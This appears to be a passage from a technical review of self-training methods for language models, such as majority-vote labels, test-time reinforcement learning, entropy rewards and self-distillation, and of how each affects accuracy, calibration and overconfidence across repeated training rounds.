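After training, a single reasoning trace was about as accurate as the original model's majority vote on GSM8K, and more accurate on OpenBookQA and ANLI-A3. The majority vote also became more accurate, which can't happen in the two-answer example because the more likely answer there never changes. A real network uses the same weights for every question, so training on questions it mostly gets right can improve its answers to others. Accuracy also rose on six benchmarks that were not in the training data. Most of the gain on GSM8K depended on including the reasoning in the training data, since training on the winning answers alone raised single-trace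 accuracy only to 61.6%.

Huang, Gu and colleagues also plotted vote share against correctness on the GSM8K training questions, and describe the shares as well calibrated. Wrong majority answers tended to have fewer votes. The filter keeps every trace that agrees with the majority answer, so answers with fewer votes contribute fewer training examples. If the majority answer gets 90% of the votes on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and is correct at those same rates, 30% of the labels are wrong but only 24% of the kept traces have a wrong answer.

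Good calibration before training doesn't carry over to the training targets. If 18 of the 32 traces for a question agree, and that share is a calibrated estimate of accuracy, the majority answer will be wrong about 44% of the time. But training on the majority answer discards the other 14 traces, so all the remaining examples for that question end in the same answer.

The paper has indirect evidence that the model became more confident, though it doesn't report calibration after training. The best temperature for sampling votes rose from 0.7 before training to 1.2 after, and Huang, Gu and colleagues attribute the increase to lower entropy. If training had only scaled the logits, they would be about 1.7 times as large, enough to raise 60% confidence to 67%. This estimate is rough because they tried only four temperatures on two benchmarks.

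### Rewarding agreement

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without seeing their answers. At each step, the model writes 64 responses to a question, and the most common answer becomes the label. Half of the responses then go into training, with a reward of 1 if they match the label and 0 if they don't. The optimiser makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The updated model's responses determine the next label, so a question's label can change during training.

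Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. On MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, and the learning curve came close to that of a model trained on the true answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished with single-response accuracy more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy.

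Part of these gains probably came from learning to finish and format answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applied the method to the instruction-tuned version of the model, partly to avoid formatting problems. That version went from 73.2% to 77.9%, so the untuned model ended roughly where the tuned one started. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the untuned model started at only 25.9%, with responses averaging 2,339 tokens. Training on those problems alone raised its accuracy to 71.2% and cut the average length to 624 tokens.

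Reinforcement learning tends to make a model more overconfident than the single step in the example does. For a fixed label, the expected reward equals the model's probability of giving the majority answer, so it is highest when that probability is 1. Training would therefore keep raising the probability in the example past 0.683 towards 1. The reward stops changing the model only when all the sampled responses agree, because then no response earns more than the average reward.

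In *AQA-TTRL*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this loss of signal while training models to answer questions about audio recordings. They sampled four responses to each question and, when all four agreed, sampled another group of four, up to three groups in total. If the model gives one answer 95% of the time, a single group is unanimous 81% of the time, but three groups in a row are unanimous only 54% of the time. The extra sampling gives the model more training on questions where it is already nearly certain, which probably raises its confidence further.

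Their experiments also compare fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same majority labels. The table gives average accuracy over four audio benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one response | 64.4 | 53.8 |
| Original model, majority vote | 65.6 | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuning on majority labels | 65.6 | 56.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, with repeated sampling and larger updates for higher vote shares | 68.8 | 64.9 |

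Fine-tuning did about as well as the vote, while reinforcement learning did considerably better. Without the two additions, reinforcement learning still reached 67.5% on the larger model. Zuo and colleagues partly credit their results to labels that improve during training. Here the labels came from 64 votes taken in advance, so improving labels can't explain reinforcement learning's advantage. The reward also included points for correct formatting, which may account for some of the advantage.

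### Correct rewards from wrong labels

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer, used as the label, was right on only 37% of AIME 2024 problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit", in which the label is wrong but a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered at that point, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses. Zuo and colleagues argue that these accurate rewards make training reliable even when many labels are wrong.

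High reward accuracy is weaker protection than it sounds. Suppose 10 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 6 give the correct one, and the other 48 all differ. The vote picks the wrong answer, and 48 of the 64 rewards, or 75%, are correct. But the only responses with a reward of 1 are wrong. If p_m is the probability of the majority answer and p_a that of any other answer, the expected reward changes with their logits at the rates

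majority answer: p_m(1 − p_m)

any other answer: −p_m · p_a

Training lowers every logit except the majority answer's. It lowers the correct answer's logit six times as much as each scattered answer's, because the correct answer is six times as common. On this question, the model becomes less accurate and more confident in the wrong majority answer. The improvement on AIME therefore more likely came from problems where the majority answer was correct, and from changes such as better formatting that help on every problem.

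### Errors that more votes can't fix

Wang and colleagues split the error of the vote into two parts. Population-majority bias occurs when the answer that would win with unlimited samples is wrong. Finite-rollout variation occurs when the sampled winner differs from that answer by chance. For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that a vote of m samples picks the other answer. Then

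probability that the vote is wrong = B + (1 − 2B) · V

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of ρ, then

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

More samples therefore quickly remove the variation but not the bias. In the two-answer example, ρ is 0.6 on questions where the model's favourite answer is right and 0.4 on the rest. Going from five votes to 101 lowers the error from 32% to 2% on the first group and raises it from 68% to 98% on the second. The average error falls from 46% to 40%, which is the fraction of questions with a wrong population majority. The average can't go lower without a change in the model or some outside information.

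The experiments are consistent with this account. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC using majority votes over 16, 32 and 64 samples, and the larger votes gave steadier labels and more stable improvement. They also trained a weaker general model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. Its labels stayed almost entirely wrong, but the average share of samples giving the most common answer rose towards 100%, and its accuracy eventually fell to zero. Measured by vote share, its confidence ended nearly 100 percentage points above its accuracy.

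This is an extreme case, since the model could initially solve hardly any of the problems. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept or recovered about 90% of the problems its original vote had solved and also solved some new ones. The outcome seems to depend heavily on how often the original majority is right.

Vote share can help identify labels that might change in another sample, but not a wrong answer that the model strongly favours. Wang and colleagues propose updating the model more cautiously when the share is low. Their method matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It collapsed only twice, both times on AIME 2025 with models that started below 1% accuracy, where most of the error was probably bias. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a popular wrong answer gains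 votes from round to round, and uses an external tool to check answers. A tool can correct bias because it adds information that the votes lack.

### Low entropy as the reward

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, dispense with the vote and reward confidence directly. Their method, RENT, scores a response by the average entropy H of the model's next-token distributions p_t over the response's N tokens, with a minus sign:

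reward = −(1/N) · Σ H(p_t)

The optimiser then makes the lower-entropy responses to each question more likely. Unlike voting, the method doesn't require comparing short final answers, so engineers could apply it to essays or other open-ended text.

The table shows how several rewards affected the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The format reward depends only on whether the answer is in the required format, and the random reward is assigned regardless of the response.

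| Reward | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AMC (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Correct format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Agreement with the majority | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Low entropy | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

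Rewarding low entropy raised average accuracy by 7.5 points, but the format reward or even a random reward could produce about a third of that gain. The low-entropy reward's advantage over majority voting comes mostly from AIME, where a difference of ten percentage points is only three problems.

Prabhudesai and colleagues plot confidence and accuracy rising together during training. They conclude that the model is well calibrated overall despite some overconfident answers, though they warn that overconfidence could make the method fail catastrophically. They don't report a calibration error, and the plots can't establish calibration, because confidence and accuracy can rise together by very different amounts. In the two-answer example, confidence rises by 38 points and accuracy by less than eight.

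They also tested which tokens' entropy best predicts a correct answer before training. Entropy near the end of a response predicted correctness much better than entropy near the beginning, but the entropy of the final answer's tokens alone predicted it poorly. This is probably because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so those tokens have low entropy whether the reasoning is right or wrong.

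Later tests found the method unstable. When Wang and colleagues ran it on five models and six benchmarks, training collapsed in 11 of the 30 runs, compared with three for majority voting. One of the collapses was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, for which Prabhudesai and colleagues report 82.3% accuracy. Differences in training length or other settings may explain the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and scored the final model, so a run that improved at first and then collapsed counts as a failure. Some runs did badly without collapsing completely. For example, on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% with majority voting and to 5.2% with the entropy reward.

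### Keeping only the confident answers

Another response to unreliable labels is to train only on questions where the model is confident. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak. It accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict consensus, and also uses negative labels to rule out some answers. Strict consensus should remove most labels that won the vote by chance, but a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time still passes. Requiring strict consensus also concentrates training on questions where the model is already most certain.

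In the trivia experiment, selecting the more confident half of the answers made the model overconfident, with a drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. Accuracy and AUROC were almost the same for both, so the selection mainly raised confidence and hardly affected the ranking. Sumit and colleagues call the finding a warning rather than a result because they tested only one selection rule with one seed.

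Sumit and colleagues cite a proof by Fu and colleagues (2025) that filtering by the model's own confidence can prevent model collapse, in which repeated training on generated text narrows the model's output distribution and eventually harms performance. That proof concerns a different procedure, in which a fixed copy of the original model scores several candidate answers to each prompt. Even where such a filter prevents collapse, it may leave the model overconfident.

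## Self-distillation from a teacher that has seen the answer

A reference solution adds information about which answers are right, unlike a majority vote. Rejection sampling uses the solution to filter the model's attempts. Engineers can instead put the solution in the model's prompt, record the resulting predictions, and train the model to make the same predictions without it. These targets are soft, like those that often improved calibration in image classifiers. But an image classifier's teacher and student get the same image, while the teacher here is the model with the solution in its prompt, so it has information that the student won't have in use.

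### One model as student and teacher

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of on-policy self-distillation called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). As in other on-policy self-distillation, the student writes a response from the question alone, and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token of that response. In SDFT, the teacher's prompt also contains an expert's response to the question and an instruction for the teacher to answer in its own way.

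*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which needs no expert. Its teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from a crashed program, or a different attempt by the student that passed the check.

Both papers define the loss as the reverse (or backward) Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the positions t in the student's response and the tokens v in the vocabulary:

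loss = Σ_t Σ_v p_S(v) · ln(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

Here p_S is the student's probability for the token, given the question and the response so far, and p_T is the teacher's, given the same text plus the privileged context. The gradient updates only the student. If the student gives Sydney a probability of 0.8 and Canberra 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the loss at that position is 3.19 nats.

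The extra information makes the teacher much more accurate. On a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples alone and all of them with the expert's response in its prompt. Students can learn a lot from such teachers. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, five hours of SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry questions from 41.2% to 80.9%, compared with 74.5% after five hours of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers.

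In practice, both methods used divergences other than the reverse one. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with the forward divergence, which swaps the student and teacher in the formula. Hübotter and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it made training more stable. It averages how far the student and the teacher each are from the midpoint between them. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that, for any given piece of text, the ideal student under SDFT is the teacher itself. The choice of divergence matters when the student can't match the teacher.

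### Certainty without the evidence

In the shell problems, for example, multiplying by three is right 60% of the time and multiplying by four is right the rest of the time. A teacher that sees the solution assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct reading of each problem. The student can't tell the problems apart, so it has to assign the same probability to multiplying by three in all of them. The table gives the value of that probability that minimises each loss.

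| Loss | Teacher 99% certain | Teacher 99.9% certain |
|---|---|---|
| Forward divergence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Reverse divergence | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Minimizing the forward divergence trains the student to predict the average of the teacher's probabilities, 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, which is almost exactly calibrated. The teacher's near-certain predictions favor different answers on different problems, so they average out. If the student minimizes the reverse divergence instead, it averages the teacher's log odds and becomes more overconfident as the teacher's predictions become more certain.

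*PAST* (2026) proves a more extreme result for the forward divergence, in which a completely certain teacher doesn't make its student any more certain. The student must write a string of T identical bits and picks each bit by a fair coin flip, so with ten bits it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's attempt and predicts that bit at every position, so it would always succeed if it wrote its own string. But given only the bits so far, the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's average prediction is 50/50 at every position. The student already predicts 50/50, so training leaves it unchanged.

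This protection doesn't extend to stated confidence. Suppose the student must end each response with a percentage, and the teacher, having seen the solution, would always write 100%. The average of the teacher's statements is then 100%, and the student minimizes any of the three losses by writing 100% too. That figure may well be accurate for the teacher's answers, but the student has to give it without seeing the solution.

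The teacher could instead compare the student's answer, which it reads before the confidence statement, with the solution and predict a low number when the student is wrong. Over the shell problems, the confidence it states after an answer that multiplies by three would then average 60%. Whether a real teacher checks the student's answer or states high confidence regardless probably depends on its prompt.

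### Three propositions about privileged context

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that overconfidence is a mathematical consequence of training on privileged context. They write μ(x) for the student's success rate on question x and μ_T(x, z) for the success rate when the model also has context z, and prove three propositions.

The first is that a student can't predict the teacher's success rate from the question alone. If the context carries further information about whether the answer will be right, μ_T varies between contexts for the same question, and no function of x can match it. The smallest possible mean squared error is the variance of μ_T across contexts for the same question, averaged over questions. If half the possible contexts give a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, the best single guess is 0.7, with a mean squared error of 0.04.

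Zhang and colleagues treat this best guess as the student's own success rate. The two are equal only if the student's success rate matches the teacher's average, which is unlikely in training because engineers choose contexts that help the teacher. In the tool-use example, the teacher's success rate was 100% and the student's was 42%. The student can predict such a teacher's success rate from the question because it is always 100%, but as a target for the student's confidence it is 58 percentage points too high.

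The second proposition says that privileged context lowers entropy. For a response A, question X and context Z,

H(A | X) = H(A | X, Z) + I(A; Z | X)

The last term is the information the context provides about the response. It can't be negative, so the teacher's average entropy is lower than the student's whenever the context is informative. This identity assumes that the student's distribution is the average of the teacher's distributions over contexts. A real network's distributions with and without extra text in the prompt may not satisfy this assumption. If the student assigns probability 0.99 to Sydney and an ambiguous hint leads the teacher to assign 0.6 to Canberra, entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.67 nats.

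The proposition also includes the claim that the reverse divergence forces the student to sharpen, because it heavily penalises the student for giving probability to tokens to which the teacher gives little. The shell problems are consistent with this, at least when the teacher is very certain. But sharpening depends on the loss, and *PAST* shows that it needn't occur with the forward divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues preferred.

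According to the third proposition, the teacher's success rate is a biased estimate of the student's:

E[μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

The proof assumes that the context never lowers the average success rate on any question and raises it on some, and the inequality follows directly. This assumption is reasonable for expert demonstrations and verified solutions. But the result concerns the teacher's success rate, and it applies to confidence only if the student learns to state that rate as its own. The bias also shrinks as training raises the student's success rate, because the same confident statements become less wrong.

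### Higher confidence and a smaller gap

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using chemistry questions and the tool-use benchmark. The models ended each response with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The last column divides the gap by the error rate, so 1 means total certainty. Each cell lists the figures for the original model, SDFT and SDPO, in that order.

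| Model and task | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Overconfidence gap (points) | Gap ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7 → 97.2, 93.5 | 31.0 → 49.1, 80.6 | 58.7 → 48.1, 12.9 | 0.85 → 0.94, 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 → 99.6, 97.3 | 64.7 → 67.6, 66.2 | 32.4 → 32.0, 31.1 | 0.92 → 0.99, 0.92 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1 → 88.2, 94.9 | 33.8 → 45.2, 63.0 | 49.3 → 43.0, 31.9 | 0.74 → 0.78, 0.86 |
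| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1 → 98.1, 98.5 | 54.4 → 67.6, 68.0 | 36.7 → 30.5, 30.5 | 0.80 → 0.94, 0.95 |

In all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, distillation raised mean confidence but raised accuracy by more, so the overconfidence gap shrank. ECE and the Brier score also improved in all eight. These results contradict the paper's statement that distillation widened the gap in almost every setting. Most of the overconfidence on these tasks was there before training, and distillation didn't cause it. SDPO removed more than three-quarters of Qwen3-8B's overconfidence on chemistry questions.

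The results still support a weaker claim, that the models moved closer to total certainty relative to how often they were wrong. This happened in six of the eight comparisons, including every one with SDFT. The original models were so confident that the gap between confidence and accuracy had little room to grow. Qwen3-8B's confidence on chemistry could rise by at most 10.3 points, while SDFT raised its accuracy by 18.1, so the gap would have shrunk even if the model had become certain of every answer. Rescaling the original model's confidence first, as Sumit and colleagues did in the trivia experiment, would be a better test of whether training itself pushes confidence too high.

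The experiments also don't show that the teacher's extra information causes the overconfidence. GRPO has no privileged teacher, yet SDPO had a lower ECE than GRPO in three of the four combinations of model and task (for example, 0.157 compared with 0.169 for Qwen3-8B on chemistry). SDPO's ECE was higher only for Olmo on tool use. If seeing the solution were the main source of overconfidence, SDPO should have been clearly worse calibrated than GRPO.

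The prompt may explain part of the rise under SDFT. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the expert's response ends with a confidence of 1.0, directly above the instruction to answer, so a teacher that simply copied that ending would also predict 1.0. The SDPO example contains one of the model's own successful attempts, with a stated confidence of 0.8.

Testing the models on a task they hadn't trained on gives better evidence of harm. After SDFT on tool use, Olmo's accuracy on chemistry was 32.9%, slightly below the original 33.8%, but its mean confidence had risen from 83.1% to 90.3%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 8 points. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy and confidence both rose by about 6 points, and the gap hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues call Qwen3-8B's result a complete collapse of calibration, but they compare its ECE of 0.599 with that of a model trained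 on chemistry. The original Qwen3-8B already had an ECE of 0.587.

SDFT also damaged discrimination in one case. Zhang and colleagues measure discrimination as the probability that a right answer gets strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, so ties count as zero. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this fell from 0.396 to 0.085. The model's mean confidence was 99.6%, so most answers must have had the same or nearly the same confidence. The measure rose after SDFT for Qwen3-8B on chemistry and for Olmo on tool use, and fell for Olmo on chemistry. Zhang and colleagues' remedy trains the student to state its own measured success rate instead of the teacher's confidence.

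### The loss of "wait" and "maybe"

A teacher that has seen the solution can also change how a model reasons. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with doubts such as "Wait, is that right?" In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted ten words that often signal such doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, 100 mathematics problems that it solved only some of the time, and varied what the prompt revealed.

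| Added to the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its exploratory thinking | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the thinking | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Most of the drop from 182.5 to 8.8 doubt words per response comes from shorter responses. They became a seventh as long, while doubt words per thousand tokens fell by about two-thirds, from 14.0 to 4.7.

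To test whether this style matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct responses written with the full solution in the prompt or 800 correct responses written without it. The original model scored 54.8% on AIME 2024. It scored 51.0% after training on the responses written without the solution, and 20.2% after training on those written with it. On MATH-500, the three scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%. All the training answers were correct, so a correctness filter wouldn't have prevented the drop. STaR's hinted retries also train a model on reasoning it wrote after seeing the answer, although the hint contains only the answer, not the full solution.

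Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, point out that two random seeds can give scores up to 15 points apart on a test as short as AIME. The difference between 54.8% and 51.0% therefore means little, but the fall to 20.2% is too large to dismiss, especially since scores fell similarly on three other tests.

SDPO had a similar effect. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost about 40% of its AIME 2024 score, and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode lost about 12%. Removing the exploratory thinking from the teacher's solution reduced the damage. Kim and colleagues also found that the divergence between student and teacher averaged 0.076 nats per token, but reached 0.516 for one form of "Hmm" and 0.285 for one form of "wait". The training signal is therefore especially strong where the student starts to express doubt, and it trains the student to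 carry on instead.

These results show only a correlation between expressing less doubt and being less accurate. To test for causation, Kim and colleagues trained the same DeepSeek model with GRPO but penalised every doubt word, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that removing the words does harm, but it doesn't show that losing the words themselves caused the harm, because a model that can't write "wait" or "check" may also stop checking its work.

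Self-distillation can improve a model's accuracy in mathematics. According to Robert and Qader, the original method by Zhao and colleagues raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 41.1%, with a peak of 43.9% at its best checkpoint. The teacher's thinking mode was on and the student's was off, so the teacher favoured longer and more hesitant reasoning than the student's. When Kim and colleagues used this arrangement, the student's responses became longer and its accuracy rose at first, then steadily declined. When thinking was on for both teacher and student, accuracy fell throughout.

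### Chemistry and familiar problems

In chemistry, by contrast, Hübotter and colleagues report that SDPO achieved higher accuracy than GRPO with responses up to 11 times shorter. They see this as evidence that good reasoning needn't be long.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry dataset has 2,400 questions but only six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions are of the same types. A model that has learned the procedure for each type gains little from reconsidering its answers. Their mathematics training set had about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests came from different sources.

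They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. SDPO also lowered the model's scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which weren't in the training data. The drop was larger when it trained on fewer problems, but scores fell even with the full set. Short, confident reasoning therefore seems to work on problems like those in training and to fail on unfamiliar ones. Olmo's stated confidence followed a similar pattern when it moved from tool use to chemistry.

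### Expressed doubt and calibrated probability

A model can write "maybe" less often without being overconfident. With the full solution in its prompt, the DeepSeek model expressed little doubt and was right 98% of the time, so its confident tone was justified. The same tone is misleading in a student model that solves a fifth of the problems. A model can also express doubt repeatedly while reasoning and still state 99% confidence at the end.

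Doubt words are also a poor estimate of the chance of error. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, examined cases where the output of four reasoning models expressed doubt without an obvious contradiction having come up. On average, the reasoning was wrong in only 24% of these cases. The doubt was still useful. When the researchers interrupted failed attempts by two base models and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", about 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. The phrase contains no information about the error, so it must work by prompting the model to recheck its work. Training can therefore remove or restore this useful habit without changing the probabilities the model would state, so a model that regains the habit can remain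 just as overconfident.

Token entropy comes closer to measuring the model's own uncertainty. In the DeepSeek model, SDPO lowered it from 0.378 to 0.248, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the model's internal uncertainty fell. In Qwen3-8B with thinking off, SDPO barely changed it, from 0.100 to 0.099, while GRPO raised it to 0.291. The doubt words had an entropy of 1.34, about 3.5 times the average, so writing fewer of them lowers the average even if the model's answers are as varied as before. Comparing answer shares with accuracy before and after SDPO would show whether the model had become too sure of its answers. That comparison is still missing, because Kim and colleagues measured words and token entropy, and Zhang and colleagues measured stated confidence.

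## What repeated rounds do to confidence

Most of the examples so far cover only one round of training. Engineers often repeat the cycle, using each trained model to generate the next round's data, so a small rise in confidence can compound.

In an invented set of questions like those in the earlier examples, answer A is right 60% of the time, B is right otherwise, and the model can't tell which answer is right for a given question. The model starts out calibrated, answering A 60% of the time. In each round, it trains until it matches its data exactly, then generates the data for the next round.

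If a share s of the samples give answer A, taking the majority vote of three samples changes that share to 3s² − 2s³. A correctness filter with one sample per question keeps 60% of the A answers and 40% of the B answers, which multiplies the odds on A by 1.5. For comparison, the last column shows soft targets from a teacher whose logits are divided by 1.5, which divides the log odds on A by 1.5 each round.

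| Model's confidence in A | Majority vote of three | One-sample correctness filter | Soft targets, teacher at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Round 1 | 0.648 | 0.692 | 0.567 |
| Round 2 | 0.716 | 0.771 | 0.545 |
| Round 3 | 0.803 | 0.835 | 0.530 |
| Round 4 | 0.899 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| Overconfidence gap after round 4 | +0.30 | +0.28 | −0.08 |

After four rounds of voting, the model is overconfident by 30 points, because A is still right only 60% of the time. The accuracy of a single sampled answer has risen every round, from 52% to 58% in total, because the model gives A more often. An engineer who tracked only accuracy would therefore miss the overconfidence.

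The vote starts more slowly than the filter but speeds up, because an answer with a larger share wins more of the votes. If the model initially favors the worse answer, giving A only 40% of the time, the correctness filter raises A's share to 50%, 60% and then 69%, which corrects the model in two rounds and overshoots in the third. The vote instead lowers A's share to 35%, 28% and 20%, making the model surer of the worse answer.

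Repeated training on soft targets lowers confidence, as it did over Zhang and Sabuncu's ten generations of image classifiers. In Mobahi and colleagues' theory, the outputs shrink each round until the model underfits.

Ghosh and colleagues ran a pseudo-labelling experiment with an ensemble of three image classifiers trained on hard labels. In one version, all three networks trained on the full data instead of random samples. Over three rounds, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 77.4%, while its overconfidence gap grew from 0.018 to 0.025, then 0.042, then 0.076. The gap grew by more each round, as in the voting example, although each round also added more pseudo-labels.

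### Where repeated selection ends

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general result about loops of this kind. They were thinking of image generators that offer several pictures, of which the user publishes a favourite that later ends up in training data. In their model, each round draws K samples and keeps one, choosing sample x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r is a fixed reward. The next model trains on the samples that were kept. With a very large K, the new distribution is

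p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p)

After t rounds, this is the same distribution that reinforcement learning would produce with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model. Each further round is therefore equivalent to weakening that penalty. A small K slows the process, because no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in one round.

The average of e^r rises every round by at least

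(K − 1)/K · variance of e^r / highest e^r

The loop improves fastest when its outputs differ most in reward, and it stops improving only when they all have the same reward. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same proportions relative to each other as in the original model.

The one-sample correctness filter in the table follows the large-K formula exactly if e^r is the chance that an answer is right, which is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. By the theorem, accuracy then rises towards 60% while the model's confidence in A rises towards 100%. The model can therefore become overconfident by 40 points even though the reward is guaranteed to rise.

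Ferbach and colleagues also ran ten rounds with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. When the reward was a separate classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce almost only aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, whichever class that was. This reward didn't target a particular class, but some classes are easier to recognise than others, and the proportions of the ten classes became more and more unequal. Selecting by confidence can therefore narrow a model's output unintentionally.

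The theory assumes a fixed reward, but a majority vote changes with the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses preferences that change with the model and lists a collapse in diversity among the risks.

### When real data stops the narrowing

The standard defence against model collapse, the extreme form of this narrowing, is to keep real data in the training set. Suppose each round uses λ self-generated examples for every real one. The next model is then

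p_next = 1/(1 + λ) · real data + λ/(1 + λ) · selected samples

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real data never exceeds

−ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

The condition requires self-generated examples to make up less than 1/K of the training data. If users choose among four pictures, for example, less than a quarter of the data can be self-generated. The average reward still ends up higher than in the real data, so some of the benefit of selection remains.

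This guarantee is weak for questions with few answers. With K = 2 and a third of the data self-generated, the bound is 0.69 nats. That still allows a model to give A with complete certainty, which is only 0.51 nats away from a 60/40 split. The mixture gives a more useful limit. Every answer keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of its share in the real data, where λ is the ratio of generated to real data. With equal amounts of each, B can't fall below 20%, half of its 40% share in the real data.

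In the two-answer example, suppose half of each round's data consists of correct answers to randomly chosen questions. Confidence in A then settles at about 0.68 under both the vote and the correctness filter, instead of approaching 1. This real data limits the overconfidence to about eight points but doesn't remove it, because the other half still favours A.

Without selection, the loop is stable under milder conditions. Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that it is stable if up to a third of the data is self-generated. Ferbach and colleagues extend this to any proportion, provided the best model the network can represent is close enough to the real data and training starts near that model. A better fit allows a larger share of generated data.

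Real data also has to suit the task. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't protect an image generator from deliberately misleading selection. Preventing collapse doesn't ensure calibration, either. In the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues, mixing in 50% reference answers left the model 19 points underconfident.

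### Repeated correctness filtering

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested repeated rounds of correctness filtering on Google's PaLM 2 language models. In each round of their method, ReST-EM, the latest model writes 32 solutions for each problem in MATH, or 64 for each problem in APPS, a programming benchmark. The researchers keep at most ten correct solutions per problem and fine-tune the original model on them.

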